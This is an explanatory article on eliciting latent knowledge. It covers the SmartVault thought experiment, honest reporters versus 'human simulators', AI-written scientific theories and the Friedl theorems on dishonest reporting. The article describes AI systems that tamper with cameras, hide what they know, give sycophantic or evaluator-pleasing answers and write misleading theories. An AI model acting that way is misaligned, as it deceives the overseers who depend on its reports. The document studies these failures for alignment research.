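# The human-simulator failure in AI-written scientific theories

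## Predictors, reporters and latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They worried that a system trained to answer people's questions may learn to give the answers people would have reached on their own instead of reporting what it knows, and that training may never expose the difference. The same failure can occur when a system writes a theory, meaning a set of hypotheses about what causes the observations. Readers then need to know whether the theory states what the system learned or only what they would accept.

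### What accurate forecasts imply

A predictor is a trained model that forecasts observations, such as the next frame of a video or the next word of a text. Many of the causes of those observations are not recorded. A latent variable is a quantity that an observer does not see directly and has to infer from its effects. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system that reads weather reports listing temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports omit sunshine, but sunshine affects the readings, so a good model can estimate it. The same variable can be latent for one observer and not for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but not for Johann Galle once he found it with a telescope in 1846. In eliciting latent knowledge, a variable is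 latent if the person questioning the model does not observe it directly.

An estimate of a latent variable is a posterior, the set of probabilities obtained by updating earlier ones (the prior) on the data with Bayes' rule. Suppose it rains on one morning in five, rain leaves the grass wet nine times in ten, and a sprinkler wets it on one in ten mornings without rain. Out of 100 mornings, 18 have rain and wet grass, and 8 have wet grass without rain. Someone who sees wet grass should therefore raise the probability of rain from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%.

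Good forecasting often requires this kind of estimate. If a process has a hidden state, and the next observation depends on that state, then the past matters only for what it reveals about the state. The best forecast of the next observation x is

P(x | past) = Σ P(state | past) × P(x | state),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The first factor is a posterior over something nobody observed.

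Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for that posterior inside ordinary language models. They gave six open models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states, which they picked partly because the models predict them well. They fitted a linear probe to recover the correct posterior from the models' internal activations. At the best layer the probe's R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, while probes for shuffled posteriors recovered almost nothing. Overwriting the part of the activations the probe read with an unrelated posterior made the predictions much worse, so the models were using it. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, had found the same structure in small models that they trained on such sequences.

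Ordinary text gives a weaker result. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, planted an eight-valued hidden variable in English-like prose by steering the model that wrote it, then trained a small model on the prose alone. A probe on the small model picked the right value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

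Good forecasts don't always show that a predictor represents hidden facts. As Balcells and colleagues point out, a model could predict such sequences well from a short window of recent letters without representing the hidden state. Their main model was typically about as accurate as a predictor with a memory of three to five letters, so they needed the probes and interventions to make the case that it represented the hidden state. Accurate forecasts are therefore good evidence that a predictor represents an unobserved fact mainly where no shortcut would forecast equally well.

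These experiments also make the facts look easier to extract than they usually are. The experimenters could fit their probes because they had built the hidden process and could compute the correct posterior at every step. A developer who wants to know about a real latent variable has no such correct values to fit a probe to. Friedl and colleagues stress that the developer also cannot write a training objective that depends directly on the variable.

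### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a story. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery. A predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge which forecast videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

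Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast video would then show a diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve the plan. The owner could install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might get around those too. Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on an arms race between the owner and their own security system.

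The forecast itself was correct. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has left with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues say, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They don't formally define knowledge, but their informal criteria include that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is why the predictor gets a low loss (its score for error in training). The overwriting experiments on language models test for something close to that.

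The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a part of the system that turns the predictor's internal state into answers to people's questions. Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, such as scenes where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They hope it will still answer correctly in scenes that nobody can follow.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

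Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learns, which depends on what it can read inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the predictor has a simple inner structure, a Bayes net, which is a graph of variables with probabilities that give how each depends on its direct causes, or parents. The net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video. Its other nodes may be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes the posterior over everything else, and outputs the posterior for the second part of the video.

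People also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. When they label a training scene, they look at the whole video and the actions, infer the values of the nodes in their own net, and read the answer from those values.

A direct translator is a reporter that restates in human terms what the predictor's internal state represents. Suppose the human net has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for each point in space, and each node records what is at that point. The direct translator searches the predictor's nodes for the diamond and sets the human node to match.

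A human simulator takes from the predictor only the actions and the video, including the forecast part. It draws the conclusion a person would draw from them and reports it. A direct translator instead reports what people should believe given everything the predictor represents.

The predictor's internal state is z, and v(z) is the video and actions it contains. The direct translator answers T(z), where T is the translation into human terms. The human simulator answers H(v(z)), where H is human inference. In any scene where the people and the predictor are both correct, H(v(z)) = T(z), so any loss that depends only on the answers is the same for both reporters. Here are their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

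| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief fakes the camera feed flawlessly and takes it | The diamond | No | Yes |

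The first three scenes can go into the training set with correct labels. The fourth cannot, because the people labeling it would wrongly write "yes". If it were included with that label, the human simulator would match the label and score better than the direct translator.

A direct translator can still be wrong, because it passes on the predictor's errors. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model rates most probable. The direct translator is meant to give honest answers. They also rename the human simulator the "evaluation simulator", because something other than a person may check the answers.

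The diamond's location was easy to translate. In an ontology mismatch, the predictor's concepts do not line up with the concepts people use. Some mismatches are mild. A weather model may have temperature and moisture for thousands of grid cells but no variable for "muggy", and a short formula would be enough to translate. It is harder to say what a correct translation would be when the predictor tracks viruses and its users think that bad air causes flu. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, where a network's internal workings correspond to nothing people would recognize as a concept. When ARC announced the report, it described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the system and its developers share one set of variables.

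Even where a good translation exists, the two reporters fit the training answers equally well, so developers need another way to favor the honest one. One candidate is a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss to favor some models over others that fit the data equally well. For example, suppose ten taxi receipts all follow the rule "three dollars plus two dollars per kilometer". A list of the ten distances and fares fits the receipts as well as the rule does, but a penalty for length favors the rule because it is shorter. For reporters, training would minimize the question-answering loss plus the penalty. Since the loss is the same for both reporters, developers need to find a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

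### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues examine proposals of this kind through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside and how people produce the labels. The builder then says which reporter should emerge in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is incoherent. If the story holds up, the builder has to find another strategy. In the opening round, the builder proposed training on easy questions, the breaker used the pair of Bayes nets as the test case, and the breaker won by describing the human simulator.

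The breaker has to show that the system gave an unambiguously bad answer despite "knowing" better. The question must concern something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and the system must understand the question and represent the right answer. A scenario in which a thief replaces the diamond atom by atom over many years would be a poor counterexample, because people could reasonably disagree about when the theft happened.

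One surviving story is enough to defeat a proposal, even if the story is improbable, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the predictor becomes and whatever training builds inside it. They fear that a method that works on human-level systems could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop a replacement.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) tells a story in which an AI system hacks its cameras. He expects something like this to happen eventually, but calls it "far from certain". Similarly, the tie in training loss in the SmartVault argument means that training could produce the human simulator, but does not establish how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter would be found by gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters.

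Breakers sometimes propose counterexamples that fail. In *My research methodology*, Christiano imagines a system that predicts the world by simulating its physics in fine detail, then notices that the story contradicts itself, because the computer would also have to simulate itself. A less extreme version, in which the model is merely lower-level or more alien than the human one, held up.

Real neural networks are not Bayes nets, which makes the central test case look artificial. Christiano and colleagues concede this but reply that a realistic predictor will probably do something like Bayes net inference some of the time, and that it would be strange for a reporter to work on messy systems and fail on a clean one. This seems reasonable for a worst-case standard, but it leaves largely open when problems would start in practice. In their rough illustration, a method that works on clean nets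 only up to a billion parameters might work up to a trillion in a messy system. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### A system that outputs theories

A theory reporter is a reporter that outputs a written theory rather than an answer to a single question. The most developed proposal for a system that would need one is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it as a non-agentic system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. One component generates theories, favoring those that are short and fit the data, and another answers questions by averaging over them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the current version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested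 AI Predictor*. In this version, a predictor approximates the posterior over statements in natural language, and an explainer proposes written hypotheses for it to evaluate and use. They call such a predictor honest if the effects of its answers do not influence what it answers, so an honest predictor can still be mistaken. The 2025 proposal says that the design must address the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues state that their results on dishonest reporting apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

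## How the failure appears when the output is a theory

In the SmartVault, people choose a question and the reporter answers it. A theory reporter's task is more open. It can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to spot because readers must judge what the text leaves out as well as what it states.

### Two ways to write a theory

The predictor receives data D, such as a series of sensor readings, and infers a state z, its estimate of what produced the data. Christiano and colleagues describe one way to build such a predictor, using a type of network called a variational autoencoder. One part of the network estimates z from the early observations and the planned actions. A second part also uses the later observations to estimate z, and a third reconstructs the observations from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes a large gap between the two estimates. The reporter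 then learns from values of z sampled from the second estimate. Each value is a list of numbers, and nothing in the training makes any one number correspond to something people have a word for.

A theory reporter turns z into a text T. The direct translator writes

T_direct = τ(m(z)).

The term m(z) stands for the mechanisms that z represents, meaning which things exist, which of them affect which others, and how strongly. The function τ puts those mechanisms into human language. (The SmartVault formulas used T for the translation itself. From this point on, T is the written theory.) The human simulator writes

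T_sim = argmax_T P(people accept T | D, o(z)).

The term o(z) means the observations that z implies, including forecasts of future observations. It corresponds to v(z), the video and actions in the vault. P is the probability that people would accept the text if they knew the data and those observations. "Argmax" means the reporter picks the text with the highest value of that probability from all the texts it could write. Acceptance can be any signal that training rewards, such as approval from a panel of experts.

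People affect only the wording in the first formula, through τ, but they determine the content in the second. Suppose two states contain different mechanisms but imply the same observations, so that o(z₁) = o(z₂). Given the same data, the human simulator must write the same theory for both, while the direct translator can write two different ones. Anything the predictor has inferred beyond the observations therefore has no effect on the human simulator's text. The text may still be right, and in easy cases both reporters can write the same theory, as they gave the same answers in the simpler SmartVault scenes.

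The weak point of the first formula is the translation, τ. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise way to specify it and can't even say why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human model both correspond to reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's concepts to the things they stand for, and from those things to the human concepts for them. The second step fails if the predictor tracks something people have no concept for. A reporter that answers people's own questions can often avoid this problem, but a theory reporter has to deal with it.

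### A world seen only through cell counts

Christiano and colleagues made their argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid world that the mathematician John Conway devised. Every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

The observers in this version of the world see only the total number of live cells in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They have used patterns in these totals to build a table of object types. Type A has size 4 and stays still. Type D, which Life players call a glider, has size 5 and moves diagonally. Two catch-all types, Active and Stable, cover whatever the observers find confusing.

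The predictor represents the cells and the rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories whose totals do not match the observed ones, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. To find the probability that a certain place holds a D at a certain time, the direct translator looks up the cell pattern for a D and adds up the probabilities of the histories with that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator reduces each history to its totals, computes what an observer with the table would infer from them, and averages the results. The direct translator therefore needs a dictionary of cell patterns, and the length of that dictionary matters once training penalizes complexity.

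Christiano and colleagues stop at questions of this kind. The extension to written theories that follows is an illustration and does not come from their report. It uses two patterns that Life players call the block and the tub:

```
block      tub

 ##        .#.
 ##        #.#
           .#.
```

Each cell of the block has three live neighbors, so all four survive. Each live cell of the tub has two, so they survive as well, and the empty cell in the middle has four, so it stays dead. Both patterns therefore never change. *Block*, an entry in the Game of Life encyclopedia LifeWiki, describes them as tied for the smallest still pattern by number of cells. The observers see a steady total of 4 for each and classify both as type A.

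The predictor can sometimes tell them apart from the totals alone. Suppose the total in an otherwise empty region goes from 3 to 4 and stays there. Only one arrangement of three cells, an L shape, grows to four in a single step, and it turns into a block. The predictor would find this out by discarding histories, but the observers can't reason this way because their table contains no shapes. Suppose also that a second object formed from a larger tangle of debris, and nearly all the histories that fit its totals end in a tub.

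Asked for a theory of type A objects, the direct translator might write:

> The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Your type A covers two arrangements of four live cells: a block, where they form a square, and a tub, where they surround a dead cell. When a D hits one of them, what remains depends on the arrangement and on the line along which the D arrives. The first object is a block, and the second is almost certainly a tub.

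The human simulator would draw on the observers' table, which Christiano and colleagues give with its rates:

> Type A is a still object of size 4. When two objects collide, they become Active. On each step, an Active object has a 10% chance of turning Stable, a 5% chance of decaying to an A, a 3% chance of decaying to a B and a 1% chance of decaying to a C. It may also emit a D or an E. Both objects are type A.

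Observers have good reason to accept the second theory. It uses only types they know and does not require them to believe in cells they cannot see. It also fits the data, because a rule that leaves the outcome of a collision to chance fits almost any outcome.

The two theories make different predictions when a glider arrives. Gliders travel along diagonal lanes, and the lane determines which part of the target they hit. LifeWiki's *Collisions of a glider with common objects* lists six lanes each for the block and the tub, and the remaining lanes are mirror images of these. A glider on the first lane listed for the block moves it two cells along one axis and one along the other, and the glider disappears. A glider on the first lane for the tub leaves a boat, a still pattern of five cells. Before either collision, the region holds nine live cells, five from the glider and four from the target.

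| Case | Final total, direct translator's theory | Final total, human simulator's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Block left alone | 4 | 4 |
| Tub left alone | 4 | 4 |
| Glider hits the block on the first lane | 4 | Left to chance |
| Glider hits the tub on the first lane | 5 | Left to chance |

The observers' rates show how much the second theory leaves open. If an Active object settles either by turning Stable or by decaying to A, B or C, it has a 19% chance of settling at each step. It ends up Stable with probability 10/19, about 53%, and as an A with probability 5/19, about 26%. The boat would count as Stable, a type whose size the table gives only as "varies". The theory gives the same odds for both targets, although the arrangement and the lane determine the final totals.

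A few experiments might not contradict the observers' theory. The observers see only a total for the whole region, so they do not know the lane either, and a run of collisions would give them a mixture of results that looks random. On some lanes either target vanishes, so they cannot tell from a final total of zero which one was there.

Telling the observers about the two arrangements would not be enough to fix the reporter. They would know what a tub is, but they would still have to guess which objects are tubs. According to LifeWiki's *Block*, the block is the most common object to emerge from random starting patterns, making up 30.9% of objects in one large census. An observer who sees a steady total of 4 would reasonably guess that the object is a block. The human simulator would therefore write "block" for both objects, even though the predictor gives the second one almost no chance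 of being a block.

The two texts can differ about a collision only if nobody has observed it or asked the predictor to forecast it. If the predictor had already forecast the glider hitting the tub, the total of 5 would be part of o(z), and the human simulator would choose a theory that allows for it. If no glider ever comes near the tub, no later total will reveal the empty cell in its middle.

### How theories differ from answers

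Readers can apply a theory to cases that neither they nor the reporter had in mind, whereas a yes-or-no answer covers only one case. This is much of why people want theories, but it also means that one mistake can cause errors in many cases. This matters to people who engineer devices in the Game of Life. LifeWiki's *Block pull* explains that the first-lane collision moves a block toward the source of the glider, and that two such gliders in a row move it diagonally back by three cells. Designers can use this to build a memory that stores a number as the position of a block. An engineer who had learned that all type A objects are alike might build the memory around a tub instead, and the first glider would ruin the device by turning the tub into a boat.

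Readers can also check a theory by using its text to predict a new case and waiting for the result, which they cannot do with a single answer. But this tests only consequences that someone can observe, and a cautious theory that attributes much to chance is hard to prove wrong. Grading theories by their predictive success may therefore not select the direct translator.

Theories can also mislead by omission, which an answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" can hardly do. Every theory leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. One workable test for a harmful omission is whether the missing mechanism would change the answer to a question readers already care about. The observers care how many cells will remain after a collision, so by this test a theory of type A should mention the two arrangements, but it can skip the history of each cell.

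This is more than Christiano and colleagues ask for. They limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", meaning questions that already have a clear meaning for people, and set aside explaining new concepts. They accept a reporter calling an event random if its causes are beyond what people understand. In one of their examples, Bob's neurons contain tiny machines. Alice asks him for a random number and he says 7. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation even if the machines influenced the choice, because people had no better account of how he would choose. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine produces "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to explain that Bob learned the answer in school.

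By that standard, a theory that attributes the results of collisions to chance might pass, since the observers have no concept of a cell. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They may be right, because someone guarding a diamond needs to know that it is gone but doesn't need to understand the physics of how it was stolen. But a scientist who wants to know why collisions turn out differently needs the missing concept, so a method that solved the narrow problem could give that scientist accurate answers without a useful theory.

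Vocabulary is another problem. People who ask questions supply the terms, and a reporter can often answer adequately in them. Christiano and colleagues suggest how it should answer users who blame flu on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the users' only explanation for such a cluster, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because they use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. A theory that used the word in the same way would do more harm, because its readers would apply their other beliefs about bad air and might clear away rotting waste to stop an infection that spreads between people.

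A direct translator could introduce a new term, such as "virus" or "cell", and define it by its effects. That works if the definition is short enough to learn, which it may not be. In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues expect most theories to break down into small mechanisms that people could read, each with a few variables. As a last resort, they allow that a theory might have to include the parameters of a specialized machine learning model, which would make it less compact. Someone could apply such a theory to new cases but learn little from reading it. The human simulator's task is easier because it can use words its readers already accept.

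### False, incomplete and unused theories

A written theory can fail by being false, by being incomplete, or by giving a rationale that played no part in the prediction. Ordinary training can produce each of these failures in a system that does not aim to deceive anyone.

A theory is a false report if it contradicts what the predictor represents. If a direct translator passes on the predictor's errors, the remedy is a better predictor. "Nothing but chance decides what a collision leaves behind" is a false report because the predictor represents fixed rules. The human simulator writes that sentence because people would accept it. The simulator's formula has no term for misleading readers or for what they do afterwards. If people found the rules about cells more convincing, the same formula would produce those rules instead.

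Scientist AI has a safeguard against one source of false theories, which is treating what people say as fact. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues convert most training text into communication acts, which record that someone said something without asserting that it is true. They reserve factual syntax for statements about how the world is, whether measured or hypothesized. In their example, a claim from the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward enters the data as a record that the society made the claim. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis whose probability the predictor has to estimate. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop the design, compares the resulting predictor to a network of theories that people can query.

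This gives the system separate ways to express "people say X" and "X is true", which a model trained only to continue text does not have. It does not guarantee that the second expression has the intended meaning. For many hypotheses, nobody observes whether they are true, so the predictor has to learn what "X is true" means from how well that statement explains other records. A variable that tracked "well-informed people would accept X" might explain many of the same records. Bengio and colleagues say that the meaning has to be fixed by the wider body of evidence, not by wording alone. They expect factual hypotheses to be favored because one fact can explain what many sources say, but they present this as a premise that needs empirical support.

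An incomplete theory can consist entirely of true sentences. Suppose the reporter writes, "Type A is a still object with four cells. After a D hits one, the region may end up with four cells, five or none." Both sentences agree with the predictor's state, but they leave out what determines the outcome. A length limit could cause this omission, and so could a panel that gives no extra credit for a mechanism it cannot check. Checking whether each sentence is true would not expose the problem, and a reader who does not know about tubs has no reason to notice that anything is missing.

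The predictor may also represent things that the reporter cannot put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that internal representations that never surface through the explainer could contain beliefs their statements cannot express, so they describe their design as a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Their safety argument relies on other grounds, chiefly that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors. They argue that such errors would be rare and would raise the predictor's training loss.

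In the remaining failure, the predictor makes its forecast without using the theory. A predictor might have memorized a vast number of count sequences and have no model of cells. Given the start of a familiar sequence, it correctly forecasts a final total of 5. Its reporter, which has learned what good explanations look like, then writes out the rules of the Game of Life and shows that a glider hitting a tub leaves a boat. The theory is true and may even be complete, but the forecast came from the memorized sequences. A direct translator would have written that earlier sequences with the same beginning ended at 5.

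The difference matters as soon as conditions change. Readers who believed the explanation would trust the predictor with any new pattern, since the rules cover all of them, but the memorized sequences would not help with a pattern unlike the earlier ones. Separate training may be enough to cause this mismatch. If one part of a system learns to forecast accurately and another learns to write convincing explanations, nothing forces the explanations to match how the forecasts were made. Experiments on current language models have found explanations that do not match the computation behind the answer.

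People do something similar without dishonesty. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a physicist who knows the equations for a flowing liquid but judges everyday flows with fast intuitions that may be impossible to verbalize. If asked why the water went left, the physicist could sincerely cite the equations instead of those intuitions. Bengio and colleagues expect the part of Scientist AI that answers questions to work partly in this way. Its theories would be readable, but the more precise answer to a particular question would often remain uninterpretable. The 2026 version narrows this gap between theory and answer by letting the predictor average over statements that the explainer proposes, so that the written argument contributes to the estimate. The predictor can also return an estimate directly, with no written argument behind it.

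Bengio and colleagues define honesty as answering without being influenced by the answer's effects. That definition would rule out a reporter that chose its theory to steer its readers, but it would not by itself rule out one that had learned which theories people accept, because that reporter can apply what it learned without considering the effects of its answer.

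## Why correct feedback does not select the honest reporter

Rewarding correct answers on questions that people can judge does not favor an honest reporter over a human simulator. As in the SmartVault, the two score equally when the labels are correct, and the simulator scores higher when they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that this training would produce a reporter that stays honest on other questions too, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and restating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But the labels come from human reasoning, so a human simulator is in one sense the correct model of how they arise.

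Developers could try to collect correct labels for harder cases. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the scene knowing what happened. Suppose a person could find a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives an answer that contradicts the operator's correct label.

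Christiano and colleagues respond by describing a better simulator, which still reasons in human terms but checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. It gets the operator's labels wrong only where the predictor also missed the tampering, and the direct translator gets those cases wrong too. The simulator fails later, when the vault's AI exploits physics that no person understands. Better-informed labelers make the simulator more accurate without turning it into a direct translator.

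### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Suppose some other feature of training favors the direct translator as much as five wrong labels favor the simulator. With 10,000 training examples, training selects the translator if fewer than one label in 2,000 is wrong. With a million examples and the same advantage, the limit falls to one in 200,000. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of advantage a "margin of error". They estimate that, with little margin, 10,000 examples require an error rate well below one in 10,000, and a billion examples about one in a billion.

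Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. Friedl and colleagues point out that honesty may still be the best policy if nobody can predict when the evaluator will make a mistake. Research on training strong models with labels from weaker supervisors supports the distinction. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study linear learners with squared error. In this setting, the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A reporter that can model human reasoning can also represent the mistakes that follow from it, so it is poorly suited to filtering them out. More data of the same quality may not help either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyzes regression problems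 in which both the starting model and the weak labels are biased, and finds that mixing the two generally does not converge on the right function.

Christiano and colleagues propose several ways to handle imperfect labels. In one, developers would no longer train the reporter to match human answers exactly. They would generate an alternative answer and penalize the reporter only if a person finds the reporter's answer unambiguously worse than the alternative. An honest answer would then not be penalized for differing from human labels in wording or other arbitrary ways. The rule is less useful for probabilities, because a person who sees that the diamond stayed cannot call a forecast of 10% unambiguously worse than one of 90%. Developers could largely avoid this problem by asking about definite states sampled from the predictor.

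An AI critic could also point out how a confident human judgment might be wrong. People would then withhold judgment more often, which does no harm as long as enough confident cases remain. Christiano and colleagues consider the critic's job relatively easy for a system that can predict both events and human opinions. Such a system may find the flaws easily, but developers would still have to train it to report them.

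Their other main remedy is to recheck the most influential labels. If a few wrong labels tip training toward the simulator, those labels should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in cases where the two reporters disagree. Developers could estimate this effect with influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change without a given example, and then relabel or discard the suspicious examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a related method, in which a network uses a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

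In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is. In one small experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with users even when they were wrong, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which no training prompt had done. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the descriptions, but three of the nine training runs stayed sycophantic. The method also requires developers to know how their evaluators go wrong, and they could not accurately describe an evaluator who misses a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

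Christiano and colleagues treat data errors as the lesser problem, although they note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, saw them as the main obstacle for sufficiently powerful systems. They expect a method that reliably finds the honest reporter with perfect labels to tolerate a few bad ones too. The harder task is to find such a method, because the honest reporter and the human simulator fit perfect labels equally well.

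### What perfect feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues turned the worry about perfect labels into a theorem. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for decisions and for utility, the score that training rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker can see. In their weather example, arrows run from the measurements to the system's answer, but no arrow runs from sunshine to the utility, because the developers do not observe sunshine. They represent a change of circumstances, such as reports from a hotter country, as a new probability distribution over some of the nodes. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its answers earn the highest possible expected utility under each of them.

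Let X be what the agent observes, Y the true value of the variable in question, D the agent's answer and E the evaluator's verdict on what Y is. In these symbols, a truthful answer has D = Y, and an honest one has

D = argmax_y P_A(Y = y | X),

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world.

An honest report can be false for either of two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with a football referee. A referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate will sometimes pass on a wrong offside call. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call. Both referees honestly say something false, the first for lack of information and the second because of a bad model of the situation. If the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, neither problem arises, and the honest policies are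 exactly the truthful ones. Friedl and colleagues prove this for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its own reward and the best policy depends on the circumstances.

Below that level of capability, rewarding the truth can teach something other than honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports a test of this on a language model trained to say whether its own previous answer was true. The training set used hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same false answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. When the training labels were correct, and so contradicted the model's belief, the honesty that this training normally produces mostly failed to generalize to other cases. Training on incorrect labels that matched the model's belief restored much of that generalization.

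The theorems about dishonesty concern more capable agents. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that learns to say whether code is correct from the verdicts of a human engineer. Suppose the engineer mislabels a random 10% of the snippets. The most likely verdict on a broken snippet is still "incorrect", so the true label remains the best answer. Now suppose instead that the engineer always misses a certain kind of overflow bug. The most likely verdict on a snippet with that bug is "correct", even though the system can tell that the code is broken. The engineer then makes what Friedl and colleagues call a learnable mistake, meaning that under some training distribution

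argmax_y P(E = y | X) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | X).

Theorem 5.1 covers this case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This is because training rewards D = E, so an optimal agent gives the verdict it expects from the evaluator. A sufficiently capable agent also has an accurate model of the world, but it gives that verdict even when its own model supports a different answer.

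Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. Let S be the set of training distributions. The evaluator is always right on S but errs under at least one distribution outside it, such as one with adversarial code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. Two utilities now fit the training equally well:

U = 1 if D = argmax_y P(Y = y | X), and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

One objective rewards the best guess about the truth, and the other rewards agreement with the evaluator. According to the theorem, a training strategy that does not favor one robustly capable agent on S over another may produce the agent that simulates the evaluator.

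Friedl and colleagues derive Theorem 5.2 from a more general result, Lemma 1. Suppose that the same policies are optimal for U and Ũ under every distribution in S. An agent that is optimal for Ũ under all distributions is then also optimal for U on S, so it counts as robustly capable in training. A strategy that may output any agent robustly capable in training may therefore output this one. If the two utilities diverge substantially under some distribution outside S, the agent will follow Ũ there and do very badly by the standard of U. The lemma applies to Theorem 5.2 because the evaluator is assumed to be right in training and wrong somewhere else, so the two utilities agree on S and diverge elsewhere.

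The theorem depends mostly on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If a strategy may output any agent that performs perfectly in training, it follows almost immediately that it may output a dishonest one. The proof mainly shows that the evaluation simulator is one of these perfect performers. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce the simulator.

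The abstract states the result more broadly, as a limit on every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. But a learning algorithm that receives only behavioral feedback could still favor one of two agents that behave alike in training. If developers had good grounds to think that it favored the honest one, the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore does not rule out penalties that favor the honest agent, but anyone who proposes such a penalty needs to show good grounds for thinking that it does.

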